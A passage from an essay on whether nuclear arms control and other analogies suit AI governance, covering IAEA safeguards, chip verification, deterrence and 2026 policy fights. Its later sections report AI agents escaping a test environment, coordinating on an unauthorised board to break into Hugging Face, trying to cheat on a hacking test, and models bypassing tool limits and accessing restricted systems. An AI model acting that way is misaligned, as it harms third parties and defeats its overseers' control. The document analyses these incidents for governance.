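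The House Foreign Affairs Committee was already looking for lessons in this failure in 1972, when it published *The Baruch Plan* ahead of a second round of missile talks with Moscow. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame the failure on growing hostility between the two powers, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring at home. Hatz reports a blunter explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a country behind in AI will not accept an agreement that fixes its rival's lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) likewise expects China to refuse a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that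 binds both countries.

The lesson about fairness may be too simple. In August 1945, before anyone had offered him terms, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and he might have rejected a more generous plan too.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode. They argue that governments took such a radical scheme seriously because the bomb was spectacular and international politics was already in upheaval. The world had seen what the bomb did to two cities, but in a passage reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they warn that a later technology may not do such visible harm before governments have to decide about it.

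### What the IAEA does

Governments accepted less than Baruch had proposed, although Los Alamos National Laboratory credits his plan with influencing later safeguards. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA began work in 1957 to promote that technology and to check that nobody used it to make weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, created most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection work. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

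The agency calls its inspections safeguards. In a country with one nuclear power station, they work like this:

1. **Declare.** The government gives the agency the station's design and a list of the uranium and plutonium it holds.
2. **Account.** The operator records every delivery and transfer, and regularly takes stock.
3. **Inspect.** Inspectors compare the records with the fuel, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits.
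4. **Detect.** They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. They aim to notice missing separated plutonium within about a month, before anyone could make a weapon from it.
5. **Report.** If the government cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council.

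This routine covers only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some at a site the agency had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs for stray particles. Laboratory tests in 1992 had already indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

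### Chips in place of uranium

Two works did the most to establish the analogy between AI chips and uranium. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how inspectors had verified three types of nuclear agreement and asked whether similar methods could work for AI trained on thousands of specialised chips. He thought the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed, provided governments prepared early. Governments would need ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly once political conditions allowed.

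*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why chips seem well suited to control. Very few companies can make them, sellers can refuse to supply them, inspectors can count them, and large clusters are hard to hide. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, are much easier to copy and share.

But an inspector might want to track three things: the chips, the training run in which developers use them to build a model, and the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). The five steps work differently for each.

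| Step | AI chips | Training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Owners list chips by serial number and place | Developers announce runs above a set size | Developers list every copy |
| Account | Match factory shipments with stocks in data centres | Add up the computing that each chip has done | Fails, because a copy leaves the original in place |
| Inspect | Check serial numbers on site | Test the developer's records against the chips | Check how well the company guards the file |
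| Detect | Several thousand chips are missing | Some computing matches no declared run | Often only when a copy turns up in use |
| Report | Workable if members agree on limits | Needs an agreed definition of a forbidden run | Too late to recover the copies |

The early steps of arms control, such as counting what exists, would be easier with chips than with nuclear material. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be missing 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without detecting the loss, whereas chips can be counted one by one using their serial numbers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, so an agency could start counting at its factories. It would have more trouble counting the millions of chips that companies have already bought without registering them, and those that China makes for itself.

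The significant quantity is harder to translate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models that developers train with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that threshold can serve as the size of run an inspector wants to catch. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of that size therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, which a developer could get from 32,000 chips in three months or 8,000 chips in a year. An inspector would have to know both how many chips were missing and how long they had been missing.

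The amount of computing needed for a given ability also shrinks as programmers find more efficient methods, whereas the IAEA has used the same figures for plutonium and uranium for decades. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement had halved about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a three-month training run that had needed 32,000 chips would need only 4,000. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each time it would have more chip owners to watch.

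Training runs are harder to check than uranium enrichment. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure what is in the pipes, but visitors to a data centre can't see whether the chips are training a model or serving paying customers. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind model, Yonadav Shavit suggested that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether they got the same fingerprints. A fingerprint that matched no declared run could indicate undeclared training, much as an unexplained particle on an inspector's swab can indicate undeclared nuclear work.

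Shavit's method needs chips that their owners cannot tamper with. It has also become less clear what counts as training, because developers now do much of it by having a model generate answers and rewarding the good ones. On the hardware, generating those answers looks a lot like serving customers.

Accounting fails almost completely for model weights because a thief can copy them without changing the inventory, as with the bacterial cultures in American laboratories. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A better nuclear precedent is physical protection, the guards and locks around bomb material, which governments cover in a separate convention. Physical protection doesn't help, however, when developers publish the weights.

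Baker returned to verification with colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips and whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once. Some of the technology had not been built or tested under attack when the paper was published.

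### How much checking is enough

Better instruments would not settle how much certainty each side should demand. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens in early 1963, when the number of yearly inspections had come to represent the superpowers' disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven on Soviet soil, to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. That summer the two countries settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, and both went on to carry out hundreds more.

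An undetected small test would have mattered less than the hundreds of legal ones. That is a good reason to follow the advice in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) to avoid "worst-case thinking and planning". Panda also stresses the tedious work of writing definitions. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Both sides knew this was inaccurate, but they could check the count. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need similar conventions for a training run that is spread over several data centres, or interrupted and resumed under another name.

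The final step of IAEA safeguards is to report a violation to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members are also the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. The IAEA mostly inspects other countries. An agreement on the most advanced AI would have to bind the United States and China, and either could veto Security Council action against itself. The IAEA is therefore a reasonable model for keeping dangerous AI from spreading to more countries, but a poor one for restraining the countries that lead in AI.

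Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024), which Hatz summarises, comes closer to the bargain behind the NPT. Member countries would regulate their own AI, share the benefits widely and together deny essential supplies to countries that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) warn that a club like this could widen the gap between countries, as critics already say of the nuclear regime. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They see no such shared understanding about AI yet.

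Treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better match for the two leaders. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, compares the failure of the Baruch Plan with the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the superpowers capped some of their missiles. Neither superpower had to hand anything to an international authority, and each could count the other's silos by satellite.

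### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that governments can rely on trust at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that if a state seemed about to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that no state would try because it would expect this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

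The sabotage would escalate in stages. A rival might start by spying on the project, then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects already face this threat, because data centres are easy targets. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear what they would do at each stage, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would be less likely to kill many people.

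MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and hides missiles in submarines so that it always can. Under MAIM, a state threatens a rival that has not attacked anyone, and the threat works only while the rival's data centres stay vulnerable. A government that believed AI would decide its future would have strong reason to disperse its data centres and build them underground. Soon after the comparison appeared, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected to it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

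Jason Ross Arnold raised another objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Radar can detect a missile attack within minutes, but a training run that will produce a dangerous AI may look like any other. A state that guesses wrong could bomb a harmless data centre or wait until sabotage is useless. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines. During the Cold War, nobody knew exactly which Soviet move in Europe would bring a nuclear response. But that uncertainty was mostly about the response, since an invasion would have been easy to detect.

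Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer analogy for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is. The United States had the bomb to itself for four years and did not attack Soviet plants. Kennedy's officials discussed destroying China's programme before its first test, but the United States did not attack it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into the secret work that inspectors uncovered ten years later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it bargain away its programme have not succeeded so far. Sabotage has sometimes delayed weaker countries' programmes, but there is little precedent for one great power using it to stop another.

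### What governments had built by December 2026

American export controls are the closest equivalent in AI to restrictions on uranium. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the current controls largely to two sources, one of which is "compute governance", the approach that Sastry and colleagues set out. Researchers had been calling chips a chokepoint for some years before 2022, so the idea may well have influenced officials. But the detailed comparisons with uranium by Baker and by Sastry and colleagues came after the first rules, so they cannot have prompted those rules.

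The US controls on chip exports resemble the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc more than they resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that join the treaty agree to its limits and receive benefits in return, but China did not agree to the chip controls and receives nothing for them. Licensing officials decide who may buy a chip, but no international inspector checks where it is a year later. The controls are also open to commercial deals that are hard to imagine for plutonium. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

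National AI institutes have origins outside nuclear arms control. Before Rishi Sunak visited Washington in June 2023, British newspapers reported that he would promote an international AI body similar to the IAEA. That October he announced a national AI Safety Institute instead. It grew out of a task force that his government had modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, with a small expert team reporting directly to ministers. The United States put its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose usual work is measurement. Both institutes test models mainly by agreement with the companies, and neither has the right to inspect a foreign data centre.

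In 2023 Guterres spoke favourably of an IAEA for AI, but in 2024 his advisers declined to recommend an agency for the time being. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on non-military AI. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments without telling them what to do. The UN panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording that closely follows the IPCC's.

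This sequence counts against a strong version of the steering view. The IAEA analogy was prominent before governments settled on the panel or the British institute, but they modelled neither body on the IAEA. Governments found a panel that writes reports much easier to accept than inspectors, whichever comparison their leaders preferred.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic made the most explicit appeal to arms control. Its *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, warned that AI systems might design their own successors without human help. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wanted a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause development, and that it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, also invoked nuclear diplomacy, arguing that fierce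 rivals had limited weapons before.

Anthropic also named differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls the proposal "AI arms control" and quotes Anthropic's admission that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic added that the inputs have many other uses, that anyone who cheated could take the lead, and that earlier verification regimes had taken decades to build. Listing differences alongside similarities is roughly what Neustadt and May recommended. Goldstein complains of one large omission, that Anthropic did not mention China when it discussed how to manage the danger.

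The treaty that Anthropic cited, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, was easier to verify than a slowdown would be. It abolished a whole class of missiles, so a single one found after the deadline was a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and American inspectors spent 13 years checking what left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. An agreement to slow AI would let companies keep training but limit their speed, so inspectors would have to measure that speed. The treaty also gives grounds for pessimism, because the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

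In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Baker had similarly advised preparing early. But in its endorsement, quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI refers only to "tools and mechanisms" and makes no nuclear comparison.

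Others used game theory to explain the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mathematicians at RAND devised the game in 1950, and strategists soon applied it to the arms race. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether restraint is rational depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning, and people who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will consider that gain very large.

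In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which would make his plan verifiable. He cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. This precedent suits a rule for American companies better than the obvious one from arms control, the inspectors at Votkinsk, because bank supervisors work inside private firms and are backed by domestic law, while the Votkinsk inspectors watched the gate of a foreign government's factory.

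*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set "speed limits" on AI that builds AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a pause and wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If Boudreaux and colleagues are right about the Baruch Plan, it will be difficult to persuade China to accept this combination, because China would be cooperating with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

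Journalists have sometimes drawn the nuclear analogy when political leaders have not. Twenty-two leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification" and bring governments together when AI passed certain thresholds. They cited no nuclear precedent, but *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) described their effort as "echoing the nuclear arms treaties". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has proposed a "technology stability" body. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair and which coordinates financial regulators without a treaty or inspectors.

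Opponents have also used the history of arms control. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) contends that China favours international limits on AI "because Beijing intends to cheat", as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. The Soviet Union did cheat seriously, but how much this mattered depended on verification. American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty with no inspectors, continued for nearly two decades. The Soviet record is therefore a stronger reason to reject an AI agreement that nobody can verify than to reject a verifiable one.

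Most of the resistance in Washington has had little to do with treaties. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the November plan outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Leaders of six technology companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

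The White House did take steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The idea has two nuclear precedents: the 1963 direct link between Washington and Moscow, and the 1986 convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, which followed Chernobyl. Governments have to concede much less to set up a hotline than to accept inspections. Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed calls for wider cooperation.

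Nuclear arms control has been weakening while people hold it up as a model for AI. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT review conference that year ended without an agreed document. Perry World House suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear weapons systems than on AI or nuclear weapons more generally. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

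## AI risks that the nuclear and wartime analogies leave out

Arms control deals with what rival governments might do to each other, but most of the AI failures that led to lawsuits and company reports in 2026 came from products that companies were selling or testing, and had nothing to do with a foreign government. Analogies with the atomic bomb and Pearl Harbor draw attention to a single catastrophe, a rival state and the theft of secrets. They help much less with harm to consumers, effects on work, private ownership of the technology, and small failures that build up over many uses.

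### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said the agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

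OpenAI then let a small outside team investigate for six days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the team's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes agents coordinating the hack on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, and that they spent days trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents worked together on the hack.

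The attack was surprising and coordinated, as a digital Pearl Harbor was expected to be. But the attackers were agents belonging to an American company, threats of retaliation could not have deterred them, and they were not after OpenAI's secrets. The useful questions were about one company's working practices, such as how secure its test environment was and why its staff did not notice what the agents were doing.

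California was the first government to sue over the break-in. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

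Californian cities and counties used nuisance law against paint manufacturers, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing lead from old houses. A court that applies the same law to OpenAI will treat the laboratory rather like a factory that lets something harmful escape. Under this analogy, the judge will focus on the owner's precautions and will not need to decide whether AI resembles a weapon.

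Bonta also objects to the popular description of the agents as "rogue". He writes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the word but accepts that AI systems pose risks. The choice of word affects who is blamed. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, similarly says that calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" can shift responsibility from the developer to the model.

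OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

### Small failures in large numbers

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

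After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found no other case as serious.

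In October, Anthropic described a group of less serious incidents from its tests and its staff's everyday use of Claude. The model had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that its owners had restricted or charged for, run commands on someone else's server and bypassed limits on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the incidents had minimal impact, and that the company briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

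These cases matter even though none would justify an emergency session of the Security Council. Companies run the same few models so many times that a fault appearing once in a million uses can still affect many people. Monitoring this requires records that show whether a fault is becoming more common, which a warning system built for one attack does not collect. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

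California's 2025 law on frontier AI reflects legislators' focus on catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies must report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one only if somebody dies or is injured, although they must also report some cases of a model deceiving its developer. These definitions would suit a stolen bomb, but they are a poor fit for dozens of AI escapes that cause no casualties.

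But lobbying may have shaped the definitions more than any analogy did. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written it, introduced a narrower bill a year later, with a high reporting threshold that was easier for the companies to accept.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing warnings from their staff. GigaLaw's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Cites 'Litany of Harms' Caused by ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case as part of a growing rebellion against chatbots' safety failings.

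Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The states say the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

If the allegations are true, these harms happened in private conversations, with no attack to detect or secret to guard. A company could protect its models perfectly from Chinese spies and still sell a chatbot that harms teenagers. The attorneys general did not need a new analogy to see this, because state laws against deceptive selling are much older than AI.

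The lawsuits are therefore evidence against a strong claim that present harms have been neglected. In autumn 2025, two weeks after signing the frontier law, Newsom signed another that requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The same legislature addressed the risk of a remote catastrophe and a present harm in one session. Critics of the nuclear analogy can still point out that most of the lawsuits came more than three years after ChatGPT's release, but consumer lawsuits usually come after people have been using a product for some time.

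### Work and private ownership

The atomic bomb put hardly anyone out of work, so nuclear history is little help in thinking about how AI might affect jobs. If AI replaces workers, it will probably happen firm by firm, as employers lay off staff and advertise fewer jobs. Economists disagree about how much of this has already happened. American employers generally do not have to disclose whether AI was the reason for a layoff. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

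Ownership is a bigger difference. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the only lawful owner of the material for bombs, and it did not allow private ownership until 1964. An official who reasons from that period assumes that the state already holds the technology and knows how it works. With AI, companies hold the models and the records of what the models did, and they employ most of the people who understand them. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave it access. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered even his subpoenas with "a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

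The imbalance in expertise may be growing. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the labs are drawing professors and students out of universities, which could leave society without the expertise to govern what the labs build. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the field's usual aim of building autonomous machines that outperform people tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite.

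Some uses of the Manhattan Project analogy do address private ownership. Leopold Aschenbrenner used it to argue that no start-up should control superintelligence. But the only remedy the analogy suggests is government control. Speakers mention nuclear power less often than the bomb, but it suggests other remedies. Since 1957, American law has required the owners of nuclear power stations to carry insurance against accidents, and it could require the same of the owners of AI models.

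### Brussels and Washington

If analogies decide which risks governments neglect, governments that use different analogies should neglect different risks. The European Union's AI Act is based on product safety law, which also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must assess the risks, keep records and put a CE mark on the system before they sell it. By contrast, the main US policy document on AI, published in July 2025, is called *Winning the Race*.

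| | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | A law passed in 2024 | A policy plan published in 2025 |
| Duties on makers of the most capable models | Test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | No general duty, and testing by agreement |
| Consumers | Bans on some manipulative systems, and chatbots must tell people they are machines | Older consumer law, and a 2025 law on removing intimate deepfakes |
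| Work | Rules for software that hires or manages people | Research and training programmes |
| Military AI | Outside the law | A central aim |
| Money for building AI | €20 billion fund for large computing centres, announced in 2025 | More than $5 billion for Genesis by July 2026, and $13.4 billion requested for the Pentagon's autonomous systems in 2026 |
| Resources for oversight | More than 125 staff in the European AI Office in 2025 | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 |

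The duties differ much as one would expect from the steering view. The spending differs less, because both governments have set aside far more for building AI than for supervising it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the computing centres to CERN, so the EU has a scientific analogy for its spending and a product-safety model for its rules. *Metaphors for AI* also reports that researchers found mostly bland metaphors in the AI Act, including a journey, a tool and, more surprisingly, war.

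The strongest rival explanation is that the EU has broad legal powers to regulate goods sold across its common market, while its members keep control of national security. Officials who wanted a European law on AI therefore had to present it largely as a law about products, whatever they thought AI resembled. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, and built it on rules it already knew how to enforce. Another explanation is that most of the largest AI companies are American, which gives Washington more reason to protect them.

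Product law also leaves out some risks. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale. Maas had warned about this gap, and the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models. His survey for the Institute for Law & AI adds that product law may miss damage to people's rights that does not count as harm to a consumer. Product law does little about unemployment, because it treats software that reliably replaces a worker as a safe product.

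Industry has influenced AI policy in both Europe and the United States. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A year later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as machinery, August 2028. The Commission said this was because the technical standards were not ready. In the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

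Comparing two American presidents is fairer than comparing two continents, because both presidents had the same legal powers. Joe Biden also treated AI as a contest with China, and his administration restricted chip exports. His 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on their most powerful models. But the same order had sections on workers, consumers and civil rights. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Both administrations talked of a race, so that rhetoric cannot by itself explain why Trump's gave these subjects so much less attention, and party politics is a better explanation.

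People who want fewer rules have still found the idea of a race useful. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of them would hold American companies back. Companies had their own reason to want this, because complying with many different laws is expensive. Not everyone in his party has been persuaded: in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. When supporters tried again through a defence bill that November, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Even in his order, Trump said that a future federal law should leave the states' child-safety rules in place.

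### What the other analogies hide

Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to who gains and who loses, and it also offers a good precedent for safety. In 1894 fire insurers in Chicago backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, and many buyers came to insist on its mark of approval. But electric current does the same thing whoever generates it, so the comparison leaves out the choices a supplier makes about how an AI system behaves, which are the subject of the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

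Someone who thinks of AI as a medicine will want companies to prove that it is safe before they sell it. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The comparison suits harmful advice and side effects that appear only after millions have used a product. However, regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses and doses, and the molecule stays the same afterwards, whereas a chatbot has no such list of uses and its maker may replace it within months. Licensing would also favour companies that can afford long trials. This would further concentrate power in private hands, a risk that the medical analogy already tends to hide.

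Aviation is the best of these models for failures that accumulate. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, so investigators can find a pattern before anyone dies. METR has proposed logging AI incidents for similar reasons. But an airline cannot easily hide a crash, whereas an AI laboratory may be the only party that knows what its agents did. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on companies' expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

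*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a broader comparison. It treats AI as a tool that may transform society as electricity and the internet did, and rejects the habit of describing it as a separate species. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, complains that current debates still grow out of 1990s science fiction.

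Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a revised position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the slow-changing institutions that limit its effects. They think many AI chief executives consider only AI's power, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. Others defend existing professions and rules as if these should never change. Kapoor and his colleagues want to take both AI's power and the institutional limits seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research that expert reviewers would accept.

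Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. An optimist says superintelligence will soon cure most diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic that trials are an obstacle, but ask whether trials could be made faster without losing their value. Analogies with the atomic bomb or Pearl Harbor would not lead anyone to that question.

For safety, they want a mixture of defences, including alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected of these defences.

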